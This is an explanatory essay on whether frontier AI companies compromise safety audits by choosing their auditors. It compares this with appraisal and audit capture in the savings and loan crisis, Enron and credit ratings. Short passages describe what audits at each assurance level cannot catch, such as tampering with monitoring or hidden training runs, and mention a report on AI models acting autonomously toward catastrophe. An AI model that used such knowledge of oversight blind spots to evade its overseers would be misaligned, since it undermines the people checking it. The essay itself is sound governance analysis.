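# Auditor and appraiser shopping in frontier AI companies: does choosing the auditor compromise the audit?

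## What auditors and appraisers do, and why it matters who picks them

Frontier AI companies, which develop general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable available, usually choose which outside body examines their safety work. Six of them (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits. A chief executive, or someone who reports to them, can therefore pick the body that will tell the public whether the company's AI is safe, so it is unclear how far the public can rely on that opinion.

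The December pledge adds dates to an accord that President Trump and the six companies signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on the models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no legal duty, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

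It also leaves "independent" undefined. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the text sets no rules for who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. The gap is real, though Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules.

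### Audits, appraisals and ratings

In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, activities and claims, then gives an opinion on whether the claims are accurate or whether the organisation meets some standard. In a financial audit, the most familiar kind, an accounting firm checks a company's annual accounts, and shareholders and lenders who will never see the books rely on the firm's conclusions.

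An appraisal is an opinion of what an asset is worth. A bank that lends against an office block needs to know what the building would sell for if the borrower stopped paying. The bank's depositors and supervisors also depend on that figure, mostly without knowing it. A credit rating is a grade, such as AAA or BB, for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Bond investors use it to decide what to buy and how much interest to demand. Here, "assessor" means anyone who gives such opinions, and "auditee" means the company under audit.

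All these opinions have value because the reader cannot check the thing directly, but the party with the most to gain from a good opinion usually hires the assessor. That party holds the records and can give the assessor access. It is also willing to pay, since a clean audit helps it raise money, a high appraisal supports a bigger loan and a good rating makes borrowing cheaper. The readers are many and scattered, and a single shareholder who commissioned an audit would bear the whole cost but share the benefit with everyone else. Rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors by subscription. In the 1970s they began charging bond issuers, partly because investors who had not subscribed could easily copy the ratings.

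This is the auditee-pays model. Its weakness is that the company being audited pays for the opinion and wants a favourable one, while readers want an accurate one. When an accurate opinion would be unfavourable, the company may engage in auditor shopping (accountants call it opinion shopping), which means choosing, changing or dropping an assessor to get a more favourable opinion. A company with nothing to hide wants a clean opinion just as much as a company with a lot to hide, so outsiders learn little from the mere fact that a company got one.

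The likely readers of an AI audit are businesses that buy the models, insurers that cover them and investors in the companies. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, thinks any of these groups might start to demand audits. Brundage founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes external audits but doesn't carry them out. The public also bears the risk but has no contract through which to demand an audit.

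### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants use "independence" in two senses. An auditor is independent in fact if the relationship with the client does not affect the auditor's judgement, so the opinion would be the same whoever had hired the auditor. An auditor is independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew all the auditor's ties to the client would still trust the opinion. Because independence in fact is a state of mind that nobody else can inspect, rules deal mostly with appearance. They forbid auditors to own shares in a client, limit how much of their income may come from one client, or require staff to wait before moving between auditor and client.

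An auditor can be independent in fact without appearing so. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed part of a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR relied partly on non-public material that Anthropic supplied for the review. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* nevertheless concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) also posted an original and an updated version of the review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. One disagreement doesn't prove independence in fact, but it is relevant evidence that a list of financial ties could not have supplied.

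An evaluator's independence can also look doubtful for reasons other than money. Critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Paying the evaluator from another source would not remove that suspicion.

Apollo Research, which wanted to do external audits itself, argued in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) that even at a well-meaning company, internal auditors may go easy on colleagues they don't want to slow down. It conceded that external auditors also face "some perverse incentives".

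### Four powers in one

To say that a company chooses its auditor is to run together four powers. A company can hold some of them without the others.

A company's power begins with selecting the auditor or appraiser. Candidates differ in method, expertise and how much evidence they need before they raise an alarm. A company that knows this can, without corrupting anyone, pick the candidate least likely to find problems.

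A company can also influence its auditor through payment. A fee that depended on the verdict would be an obvious bribe, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed proposal for such audits so far, notes that an auditor paid a fixed fee may still expect future work to depend on favourable findings. Other professions treat dependence on one client as a threat to independence once that client provides a set share of a firm's annual fees, typically 10 or 15 per cent. There are so few frontier AI companies that a specialised auditor might struggle to stay below either figure.

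Whoever sets the scope and access of an audit decides which models and documents the auditor sees, for how many weeks, and what the auditor may publish. Desai describes an evaluator who accepts a narrow scope, tests what falls inside it and issues a favourable report. Customers may then take the report as an endorsement of the whole system, although every sentence in it is true. This can happen even with an honest auditor, because an auditor cannot report on what the company never showed.

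The last power is to renew or dismiss the auditor, and it influences the audit because the auditor anticipates how it will be used. An AI company can exert similar pressure without dismissing anyone, by declining to offer early access to its next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may feel an unspoken pressure to avoid findings that would put such access at risk.

An arrangement is easier to judge when each power is considered separately. Taxes fund a government institute, so the company doesn't control its fee, but where testing is voluntary the company still decides what the institute may see. An insurer could both select and pay an auditor, and the company could still restrict the auditor's access in the same way. Changing who pays is the most obvious reform, but it doesn't change who holds the other three powers.

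### What an AI safety audit examines

Much of the outside work on AI safety so far consists of model evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a tester might give the model a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. They distinguish it from verification, which means confirming whether a specific claim is true. In an AI safety audit, as they define it, the auditor does both, using deep access to non-public information to verify the developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

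Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company: its models and the software around them, its computing hardware and how it is used, and its governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and under what incentives. Auditors would assess the risks of deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

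The wider view matters because a finding can be right about one model and misleading about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and they describe several forms:

- An auditor finds the flagship product well controlled while an internal research model with broader permissions goes unexamined.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the test, and the result no longer describes what people are using.
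- Components that are safe one at a time become dangerous when engineers join them into an agent that takes many steps by itself.
- The public interface is secure, but a thief could copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run it without any safeguards.

Practice lags behind this. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. The researchers also knew of no outside assessment of any frontier company's safety culture. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* went further than most, with a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The White House accord allows "an auditor or evaluator", so a company might try to meet it with something much closer to a model test than an audit.

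There are three main kinds of assessor. Non-profit evaluators, such as METR and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, specialise in particular dangers and often publish research. Commercial firms include Schellman, security companies that test systems by trying to break into them, and potentially the big accounting firms. Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release by agreement with developers. The whole pool is small, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialist non-profits and government institutes together probably have a few hundred full-time staff.

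### Four levels of assurance

Audits vary widely in how much trust they deserve, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. Their cost figures are rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What can escape them | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system from outside, plus some internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
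| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view inside key systems, internal records, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
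| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new evasion techniques | Several million dollars a year |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report in October 2025 with an internal review and an independent one by METR. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review among the first audits at AAL-1, the lowest level. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious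 investment began soon.

At the two lower levels, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. A scrupulous auditor with no ties to the company at all could therefore still miss a deliberate lie, and a perfectly independent AAL-1 audit is weak evidence against fraud. Depth and independence are different properties, and a reader needs both. The proposal does tie them together higher up: at AAL-3 the money must come from someone other than the auditee, and AAL-4 requires several independently selected teams. So the company loses its hold on the auditor at about the point where the auditor becomes able to catch it cheating, and nobody can yet perform audits of that kind. (Several authors of the proposal work for organisations that assess AI companies, or that could sell such services, which is worth knowing when they call for more assessment.)

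### The comparison with financial fraud

People who favour AI audits often compare them to financial audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that AI auditors "will act like financial accounting firms". But in the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, and later at Enron, executives used their power over appraisers and auditors to get favourable opinions that hid fraud. Managers of AI companies seem to be in a similar position, since they know far more than outsiders, gain from a good opinion and hire the auditor who gives it. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020, as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients.

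There are good reasons to resist the comparison. Fraud requires deliberate deception, but an AI company may sincerely be too optimistic about its own models. A financial auditor mostly checks past transactions against settled rules, while an AI auditor has to judge what a system might do in future without detailed, generally accepted criteria. An AI auditor could easily clear an unsafe system by mistake because the science is immature. Many AI assessors are also non-profits funded partly by donations, unlike an accounting firm with a large client to keep.

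Someone who takes the comparison seriously can answer that vague criteria make things worse, because an auditor who leans towards the client is harder to catch when no one can say what the right answer was. The argument from incentives also applies without anyone acting in bad faith, as long as the company prefers good news and has some say over who does the audit.

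## How executives used chosen appraisers and auditors to hide fraud

William K. Black, a criminologist who helped to regulate American savings and loans in the 1980s, coined the term "control fraud" for cases in which the person who controls a seemingly legitimate organisation, usually the chief executive, uses it to commit fraud. Unlike a dishonest clerk, who has to get past the company's checks, a dishonest chief executive hires the people who do the checking, sets their pay and picks the outside auditor. Black's *Testimony before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2010) calls accounting the "weapon of choice" for control fraud in finance.

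Black developed the idea from the savings and loan crisis. Savings and loans, or thrifts, took deposits and lent the money to home buyers. The federal government insured the deposits, so depositors had little reason to check a thrift's finances. When interest rates rose in the 1970s, thrifts had to pay more for deposits than their old mortgages earned, and by 1980 the industry as a whole owed over $100 billion more than its assets were worth. *Looting* (Akerlof and Romer, 1993) describes how the government loosened the rules instead of closing the insolvent thrifts. The new rules let thrifts lend far more freely to property developers and let one person own a whole thrift. Regulators also cut the capital thrifts had to hold (roughly, the owners' stake) from 5 to 3 per cent of assets.

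### The recipe

In Black's recipe, a fraudulent lender grows very fast, makes bad loans at high interest rates, borrows heavily while holding little capital, and sets aside almost nothing for losses.

Black (2009), in *The Disastrous Unexpected Consequences of Private Compensation Reforms*, explains why a lender might want bad loans. A lender in a mature market can't grow fast by making good ones, because it would have to cut its interest rate, its competitors would match the cut, and its profits would shrink. Borrowers whom nobody else wants will accept a high rate, and those who don't expect to repay hardly care what the rate is. A lender that takes them all can report both rapid growth and a high yield, because few of the loans go bad immediately.

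The fraudulent lender protects its paper profit by keeping its loss reserve tiny. Lenders are supposed to deduct this reserve from today's profit to cover loans that will probably fail later, and an adequate reserve would eliminate the profit on loans like these. The lender also borrows heavily, which makes the profit large relative to the owners' stake. Executives then take the money out through salaries, bonuses and dividends before the lender eventually fails. These payments look normal at a company that reports record income.

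The scheme needs an inflated appraisal for each loan. If a thrift lends $10 million against a building worth $6 million, an examiner can see the problem in the file. But if an appraiser has valued the building at $12.5 million, the loan looks cautious and a loss reserve looks unnecessary. A clean audit opinion makes the whole company look sound, because supervisors and bond buyers rely on it as evidence that the profit and capital exist. Without that opinion, supervisors would have grounds to step in before the thrift had grown very large.

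Black treats inflated appraisals as a sure sign of fraud by the lender's executives, because the property secures the loan and no honest lender would want it overvalued. This argument fits the lender as a whole better than the individuals who arrange its loans, since a loan officer or broker who earns a commission on each loan gains from a high appraisal even when the lender loses. Black replies that the chief executive designed the commissions, which may be true but is much harder to prove than an order to cheat.

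He also argues that a large lender has about a dozen overlapping controls against bad loans, from the loan officer to the outside auditor, and that the chance of all of them failing independently for five years is practically zero. But the failures might not be independent. If everybody believes property prices will keep rising, a lot of honest people can make the same mistake at once.

### One loan from start to finish

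These figures are invented, but the terms are typical of those Akerlof and Romer describe. A developer wants to build an office block. Land and construction will cost $7.05 million, and the finished building will be worth $6 million, so it isn't worth building. A cooperative appraiser values it at $12.5 million, and a thrift lends the developer $10 million, or 80 per cent of the appraisal. If the project fails, the thrift can take the building but can't pursue the developer for the rest of the debt.

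| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| True value of the finished building | 6.00 |
| Appraised value | 12.50 |
| **Loan** | **10.00** |
| Part spent on land and construction | 7.05 |
| Part kept by the developer as a fee (3%) | 0.30 |
| Part returned to the thrift as an origination fee (2.5%) | 0.25 |
| Part set aside to pay the thrift two years' interest at 12% | 2.40 |
| **Income the thrift books over two years (fee and interest)** | **2.65** |
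| Interest the thrift pays depositors (8% a year on the $7.35 million that left the thrift) | 1.18 |
| **Profit the thrift reports over two years** | **1.47** |
| Loss when the developer defaults and the thrift sells the building | 4.00 |
| **Overall result** | **–2.53** |

All $2.65 million of the income is the thrift's own money, which it lent to the developer and then took back. The developer can't miss an interest payment for two years because the loan covers the interest. If the owners had put up $300,000 of capital and draw $1 million out of the reported profit, they finish $700,000 ahead, and the deposit insurance fund has to pay about $3.2 million.

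With an honest appraisal of $6 million, the same 80 per cent would allow a loan of only $4.8 million, which wouldn't pay for the building. (By 1982 federal law no longer capped such loans at a set share of property value, but an examiner could still object.) An auditor could also have stopped the scheme after a year by insisting on a $4 million loss reserve, turning a first-year profit of about $0.9 million into a loss of about $3.1 million.

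Akerlof and Romer describe how the thrift could support the appraisal in case an auditor questioned it. The thrift could lend a second developer the money to buy the project from the first at a higher price, so that a market sale appeared to confirm the valuation. At Empire Savings and Loan in Mesquite, Texas, developers and thrift owners traded similar parcels of land back and forth at rising prices, and a friendly appraiser used those prices as evidence of the land's value. An honest appraiser who looked up recent sales nearby could have arrived at the same inflated figure.

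### Bankruptcy for profit

In Akerlof and Romer's model, V is what a thrift is truly worth and M is the most its owners can take out before it fails. If M is less than V, the owners do best by running the thrift well. If M is greater, they do best by taking M and letting the thrift default on its debts, which the government has guaranteed. They then have no reason to care whether its loans are good, since future earnings will go to creditors. They will even back projects that destroy value, as long as those projects raise M. Akerlof and Romer call this looting because society loses more than the owners gain.

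A fuller version of the model includes fraud. The amount owners can extract, M(A, F), depends on the assets they buy, A, and how much fraud they commit, F. Fraud carries an expected legal cost, C(F). The owners loot if the maximum of M(A, F) − C(F) is more than the most the thrift could earn honestly.

In the model, a favourable opinion from a chosen assessor raises M. Regulators limited what owners could take out based on the thrift's reported net worth, so each dollar of overstated assets let the owners extract another dollar. The opinion may also lower C, because an executive later accused of fraud can point to the professional who approved the figures.

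In one of Akerlof and Romer's examples, an investment bank filled the role of appraiser. In 1988 the Southmark Corporation wanted to swap a group of its companies for property owned by its thrift, San Jacinto Savings. Regulators had to approve the deal, and did so after the bank gave an opinion that the companies were worth $140.6 million. By 1990 it was clear that their value was negative.

### Lincoln Savings and its three audit firms

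Charles Keating's American Continental Corporation, a Phoenix property company, bought Lincoln Savings and Loan of Irvine, California, in February 1984 for $55 million, according to *Charles Keating Trials*. Much of the profit Lincoln then reported came from land deals in which it had, in effect, financed the buyer. In 1987, for example, it sold about 1,000 acres of Arizona desert for $14 million and booked a profit of about $11 million, although the down payment came from money Lincoln had lent to someone else. The sale price served the same purpose as an inflated appraisal, and the auditor had to decide whether the sale was real.

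Three large accounting firms worked on Lincoln's books in four years. The Los Angeles Times' *Probe of Lincoln S&L's Outside Auditors Planned* reports that Arthur Andersen audited Lincoln through 1985 and Arthur Young audited it for the next two years. In 1987, while federal examiners were investigating the thrift, Arthur Young and one of its Phoenix partners, Jack Atchison, vouched for Lincoln in a letter to a public official. Regulators later alleged in a racketeering suit that the letter misrepresented Lincoln's condition and helped prolong the examination. In 1988 Atchison left Arthur Young to work for Keating's company.

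It isn't known when Atchison first considered taking the job, so the move doesn't prove that he had been lenient with the client. But a partner who hopes to work for a client has a reason to please it that wouldn't appear in a list of audit fees. In November 1985, Keating also offered a well-paid job to Edwin Gray, the country's top thrift regulator. Gray refused it and later called the offer an attempt to "buy me out" (Los Angeles Times' *Big-Name Staff at Issue in Lincoln S&L Furor*).

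Arthur Young quit over American Continental's results for the third quarter of 1988. The company wanted to record a $56 million profit from a share swap with the British financier Sir James Goldsmith, and Arthur Young disagreed. Arthur Young's replacement, Touche Ross, suggested asking regulators before booking the profit, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to allow it. American Continental reported a $36 million loss for the quarter.

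Keating seems to have gained more from the clean opinions of earlier years, which gave him time, than from shopping for a new auditor. Arthur Young did eventually refuse him, and Touche Ross did not simply agree to what he wanted. Investors alleged that favourable audits helped delay the government's seizure of Lincoln by more than a year. During that time, American Continental sold nearly $200 million of its own risky, uninsured bonds through Lincoln's branches to about 22,000 people. Arthur Young's lawyer denied any wrongdoing and said the firm stood behind its audits.

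Regulators seized Lincoln in April 1989. At the time, experts expected the failure to cost taxpayers up to $2.5 billion, which would have made it the most expensive thrift rescue until then. Akerlof and Romer later listed the cost as $2.8 billion. When Keating's company sued to get Lincoln back, Judge Stanley Sporkin asked why none of the many accountants and lawyers involved had blown the whistle (quoted in Berkheiser, 1992).

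### Gresham's dynamic and the appraisers' petition

Executives may have been able to hide fraud partly because the auditors and appraisers who would have reported it didn't get the work. Gresham's law holds that bad money drives out good, since people spend debased coins and hoard sound ones. Black uses "Gresham's dynamic" for a market in which assessors who give clients the results they want win the business, and honest ones have to do the same or leave. The national commission that investigated the thrift crisis concluded that abusive thrift operators had "sought out compliant and cooperative accountants" and that, as a result, bad professionals forced out good ones (quoted in Black, 2012, *Prepared Testimony of William K. Black*).

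A lender can raise appraisals without bribing anyone, by choosing which appraisers get work. Suppose it uses ten appraisers, and two of them usually come in at the price the deal needs. The lender sends those two more work and stops calling the two strictest, and the other six notice. After about a year the average appraisal is higher, although no appraiser has received an improper instruction and prosecutors would struggle to find a conspiracy.

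American appraisers complained of this practice during the next housing boom. From 2000 to 2007 they circulated a petition that 11,000 of them signed, and they eventually delivered it to officials in Washington. In it they charged that lenders were pressing appraisers to overvalue homes, "blacklisting honest appraisers" and giving the work to people who would hit the target price. Black's *The Appraisers' Warning of the Lenders' Fraud Epidemic*, published by New Economic Perspectives, quotes this account from the official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis.

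A blacklist was hard to challenge because lenders had good reason to exclude appraisers who were incompetent or who inflated their valuations, and careful lenders had long done so. A lender could use the same kind of list to exclude appraisers who refused to inflate, and an outsider who saw the list couldn't tell which purpose it served.

The petition's signers had a grievance and a commercial interest, and the petition doesn't show how many valuations were false. But 11,000 people signed it, accusing their own customers, and other evidence points the same way. In one survey 90 per cent of appraisers reported pressure to raise valuations, up from 55 per cent in 2003. In 2007 New York's attorney general sued eAppraiseIT, a company that arranged appraisals for the lender Washington Mutual. He alleged that it had given in to pressure from the bank to use a list of "proven appraisers" who inflated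 values. If that is true, the bank could still choose its appraisers even though it used an intermediary.

Thrift appraisers had behaved well as a profession two decades earlier. Black recalls that appraisers determined to end appraisal fraud were the only professionals who supported his agency's crackdown in the 1980s, while the big audit firms opposed it. A profession can therefore have high standards and many honest members even when dishonest ones get most of the work.

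### Enron and Andersen

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, never needed to change its auditor. Arthur Andersen audited it from the mid-1980s until Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen's worldwide revenue was more than $8 billion, so Enron supplied less than 1 per cent of it, far below the 10 or 15 per cent usually treated as a warning sign. But much of the Houston partners' standing in the firm depended on this one account. In February 2001 Andersen's partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it.

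Much of Enron's fraud used off-balance-sheet entities. A company's accounts normally have to include the debts and losses of any business it controls. Under the rules of the time, Enron could leave out certain entities if an independent investor controlled them and had put money worth at least 3 per cent of their assets at real risk. Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran partnerships that invested in some of these entities and did business with Enron.

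Several of the entities, known as the Raptors, promised to compensate Enron if certain of its investments fell in value, which let Enron leave those losses out of its reported profit. But the Raptors' ability to pay depended mainly on Enron's own shares, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. When the investments and the shares fell together, the Raptors couldn't cover the losses. In 2002, a committee of Enron's board led by the law professor William Powers found that these deals had inflated reported earnings by almost $1 billion in little more than a year, and that Fastow had made more than $30 million from his partnerships.

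Carl Bass, a member of Andersen's Professional Standards Group, disagreed with the accounting for several of Enron's transactions. Audit teams consulted the group's in-house experts on difficult questions, but Andersen let the teams overrule the group's advice, and the Enron team did. Enron's chief accounting officer complained about Bass, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters. The episode became public in 2002, when a House committee released internal Andersen memos.

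Enron thus got much of the benefit of auditor shopping without changing firms. An American public company that replaces its auditor has to disclose recent disagreements over accounting, as American Continental's investors could have learned when Arthur Young left, but Enron didn't have to announce the removal of one partner. Removing Bass probably didn't change the outcome by itself, since the audit team had already overruled him while he was still involved, but everyone else at Andersen could see that they might be removed too if they objected.

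Pontell, in *White-Collar Crime and Major Financial Debacles in the United States*, treats Enron as a control fraud like those at the thrifts, and criticizes regulators for learning virtually nothing from the thrift crisis. Congress responded to Enron in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which gave a committee of each public company's board the power to hire the company's auditor.

### How much of the damage was fraud?

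Economists and criminologists have argued, mostly with evidence from the thrifts, about Black's larger claim that control fraud drives whole financial crises. Few people deny that Keating and Fastow committed fraud.

Estimates of fraud's share of the thrift losses vary widely. Bert Ely, a financial analyst, put it at $5 billion, or 3 per cent of a total cost of $147 billion (Roanoke Times' *Fraud Little Factor When Thrifts Fail, Study Finds* (1990)). The national commission found estimates from 3 to 33 per cent and settled on 10 to 15 per cent. Pontell complains that the commission gave no data for that figure, and one commissioner, Elliott Levitas, dissented because he thought the figure was too low. Hagan and Benekos's *Great Savings and Loan Scandal* (1991) reported a range of 25 to 50 per cent.

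Ely's figure looks too low unless he used a very narrow definition of fraud. Lincoln alone cost between $2.5 billion and $2.8 billion, which would be at least half of his national total.

The larger percentages in this debate often measure only how many failed thrifts contained any fraud. William Seidman, who ran the federal clean-up, said that investigators had found fraud in 60 per cent of failed thrifts and that it was the main cause of failure in half of those (*The Failure of Madison Guaranty and the Savings & Loan Crisis*). The General Accounting Office, which audits government for Congress, studied 26 failed thrifts and found fraud or insider abuse in every one (Los Angeles Times' *Fraud May Have Big Role in S&L Failures, GAO Says*). Those 26 accounted for more than half of the insurance fund's estimated losses over the period, but a thrift can contain fraud and still fail mainly for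 another reason.

Interest rates clearly started the crisis. The FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits, cites an estimate that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. The final cost was about $160 billion, and the question is why it grew so much.

Akerlof and Romer tried to estimate the damage from looting by comparing two kinds of thrift. Some had shareholders, who could profit from looting, while others were mutuals, which were owned by their depositors and gave managers much less chance to profit from it. Between 1983 and 1988, 26.8 per cent of the shareholder-owned thrifts failed, against 8.1 per cent of the mutuals. Akerlof and Romer calculated that if every thrift had behaved like a mutual after 1982, the clean-up would have cost slightly less than $60 billion in 1993 money, instead of the actual $140 billion.

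That leaves about $80 billion to explain, though not all of it was necessarily fraud. The usual alternative explanation is "gambling for resurrection", in which the owners of a failing thrift make wild bets because the government will cover any losses. Akerlof and Romer answer that a gambler still wants to win, and so would at least check the borrowers. But many thrifts kept no proper records of their loans, and some didn't even have borrowers fill in an application.

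Two economists who commented on *Looting* when it came out were only partly convinced. Robert Hall thought the comparison with mutuals pointed towards looting, but he noticed that the paper had little evidence of owners getting rich. He thought they might have been caught up in a frenzy of bad deals. Gregory Mankiw pointed out that gambling and looting go well together, since a gambler who might lose everything would be wise to take some money out first. He also thought it hard to tell a hopeless loan from an unlucky one. He suggested that people might have called the Texas lenders far-sighted if the price of oil had doubled in 1986 instead of halving.

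In a 1995 paper that Pontell summarises, Black, Kitty Calavita and Pontell tested the rival explanations against the worst failures. If owners had been gambling, they should have chosen their risks carefully, spread their bets and sometimes won. If they had been incompetent, they should have improved with experience and welcomed advice from regulators. The researchers concluded that only deliberate abuse by insiders fitted the pattern. This is useful evidence about the worst cases, but it can't show fraud's share of the total, and the researchers weren't neutral. Black had fought these thrifts as a regulator, and Keating had sued him personally for $400 million.

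On this evidence, high interest rates and slow regulators created the crisis, and fraud made it considerably worse, though nobody has measured by how much. Even the commission's cautious estimate of 10 to 15 per cent would mean fraud cost taxpayers roughly $16 billion to $24 billion.

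## How the choice of assessor biases the result, even among honest assessors

A company's power to choose its assessor can bias opinions in its favour even when every assessor is honest and its executives, unlike Keating and Fastow, believe everything they say. The company can collect several honest opinions and publish only the most favourable, hire an assessor it knows to be lenient, or keep an assessor who would like to be hired again. A rule that prevents one of these practices may still allow the other two.

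### Publishing the best of several opinions

Honest auditors make mistakes. Suppose an auditor who examines an unsafe AI company wrongly passes it 10 per cent of the time. If the company can try up to n auditors, and nobody outside hears about the failures, its chance of getting a pass is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 27 per cent with three auditors and 41 per cent with five, even though none of them has lowered their standards.

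To see what this does to someone reading the audit report, take 1,000 companies, 200 of them unsafe, and suppose auditors pass safe companies 90 per cent of the time. If each company has one audit, 20 unsafe companies and 720 safe ones pass, so the chance that a company with a pass is unsafe is 20/740, or 2.7 per cent. If each company can quietly try up to five auditors, 82 unsafe companies pass and so do practically all 800 safe ones. The chance is then 82/882, or 9.3 per cent. This is an application of Bayes's rule:

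P(unsafe | pass) = P(unsafe) × P(pass | unsafe) ÷ P(pass)

| Auditors the company can try in secret | Unsafe companies that get a pass | Safe companies that get a pass | Chance that a company with a pass is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 27% | 99.9% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 41% | almost 100% | 9.3% |
| 10 | 65% | almost 100% | 14.0% |
| 20 | 88% | almost 100% | 18.0% |

With unlimited tries, the last column returns to 20 per cent, the reader's estimate before seeing any audit. This also hurts safe companies. A company that passed on its first attempt deserves the 2.7 per cent figure, but a reader who suspects secret retries will treat it like all the others.

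The result changes a lot if the company discloses every engagement. In this example an unsafe company is nine times as likely as a safe one to fail an audit, and a safe one is nine times as likely to pass. One failure and one pass therefore cancel out, and the reader's estimate of the chance that the company is unsafe returns to 20 per cent. After four failures and a pass, that chance is over 99 per cent. For disclosure to work, the company would have to register each audit before it knew the result, since otherwise it could later describe a failed audit as informal advice. The register would also need to show what happened between audits, because a company that fails, repairs the fault and then passes with another auditor has used auditing properly.

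The arithmetic assumes that auditors make their mistakes independently. If they all run the same tests and share the same blind spots, they will all reach the same verdict on an unsafe company, so trying five in secret gives it no better chance of a pass than trying one. If the five auditors all agree half the time and err independently the other half, an unsafe company gets a pass 25 per cent of the time, and a company with a pass has a 6.3 per cent chance of being unsafe. But shared blind spots also make an honest second opinion less useful. Two passes from independent auditors would cut the chance that a company is unsafe to 0.3 per cent, while two passes from auditors who always agree leave it at 2.7 per cent.

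Issuers of securities could secretly try several rating agencies almost for free. They usually paid an agency only if they wanted its rating published, and they could go to another if they didn't like the rating it proposed. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, quote Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, acknowledging that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on". Clarkson added that the market didn't know which agencies had seen a deal without being hired to rate it.

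### Why complexity makes shopping worse

The issuer's gain from shopping depends on how much the agencies disagree. If each agency is right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one grade, the higher of two ratings will on average be 0.56 grades too high, and the highest of three 0.85 grades too high. If the standard deviation is only a tenth of a grade, the bias also shrinks to a tenth, and the issuer gains little from shopping.

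Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp built a theory of ratings inflation on this point in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), and they explain it more plainly in a column for CEPR, a network of economists. Agencies give a simple bond nearly the same rating. The issuer then publishes all the ratings, because investors pay more when more information makes them less uncertain. Agencies may disagree about a complicated bundle of mortgages, and above some level of complexity the issuer does better by hiding the worst rating. An issuer who intends to shop may even make the product more complicated to get a wider range of ratings to choose from.

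The theory is meant to explain why obvious ratings inflation appeared only in the 2000s, even though issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s. Skreta and Veldkamp infer that the incentive had existed all along but had little effect until the products became complex enough. They also consider whether the inflation was an honest mistake. Complexity alone should have produced errors in both directions, so that explanation works only if many agencies made the same error, such as underestimating how often mortgages default together. This seems quite plausible, and it would also explain one of the facts they cite to support their theory, that complex products defaulted more often than simple bonds with the same rating.

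Complexity can also bias a rating when only one agency is involved. An issuer can't argue with a rating that follows from clear rules, but if the rules call for judgement, the agency can defend several ratings and the issuer can press for the highest. AI auditors have few settled rules and assess a new kind of product, so on both counts they seem closer to the agencies that rated mortgage bundles than to those that rated simple bonds.

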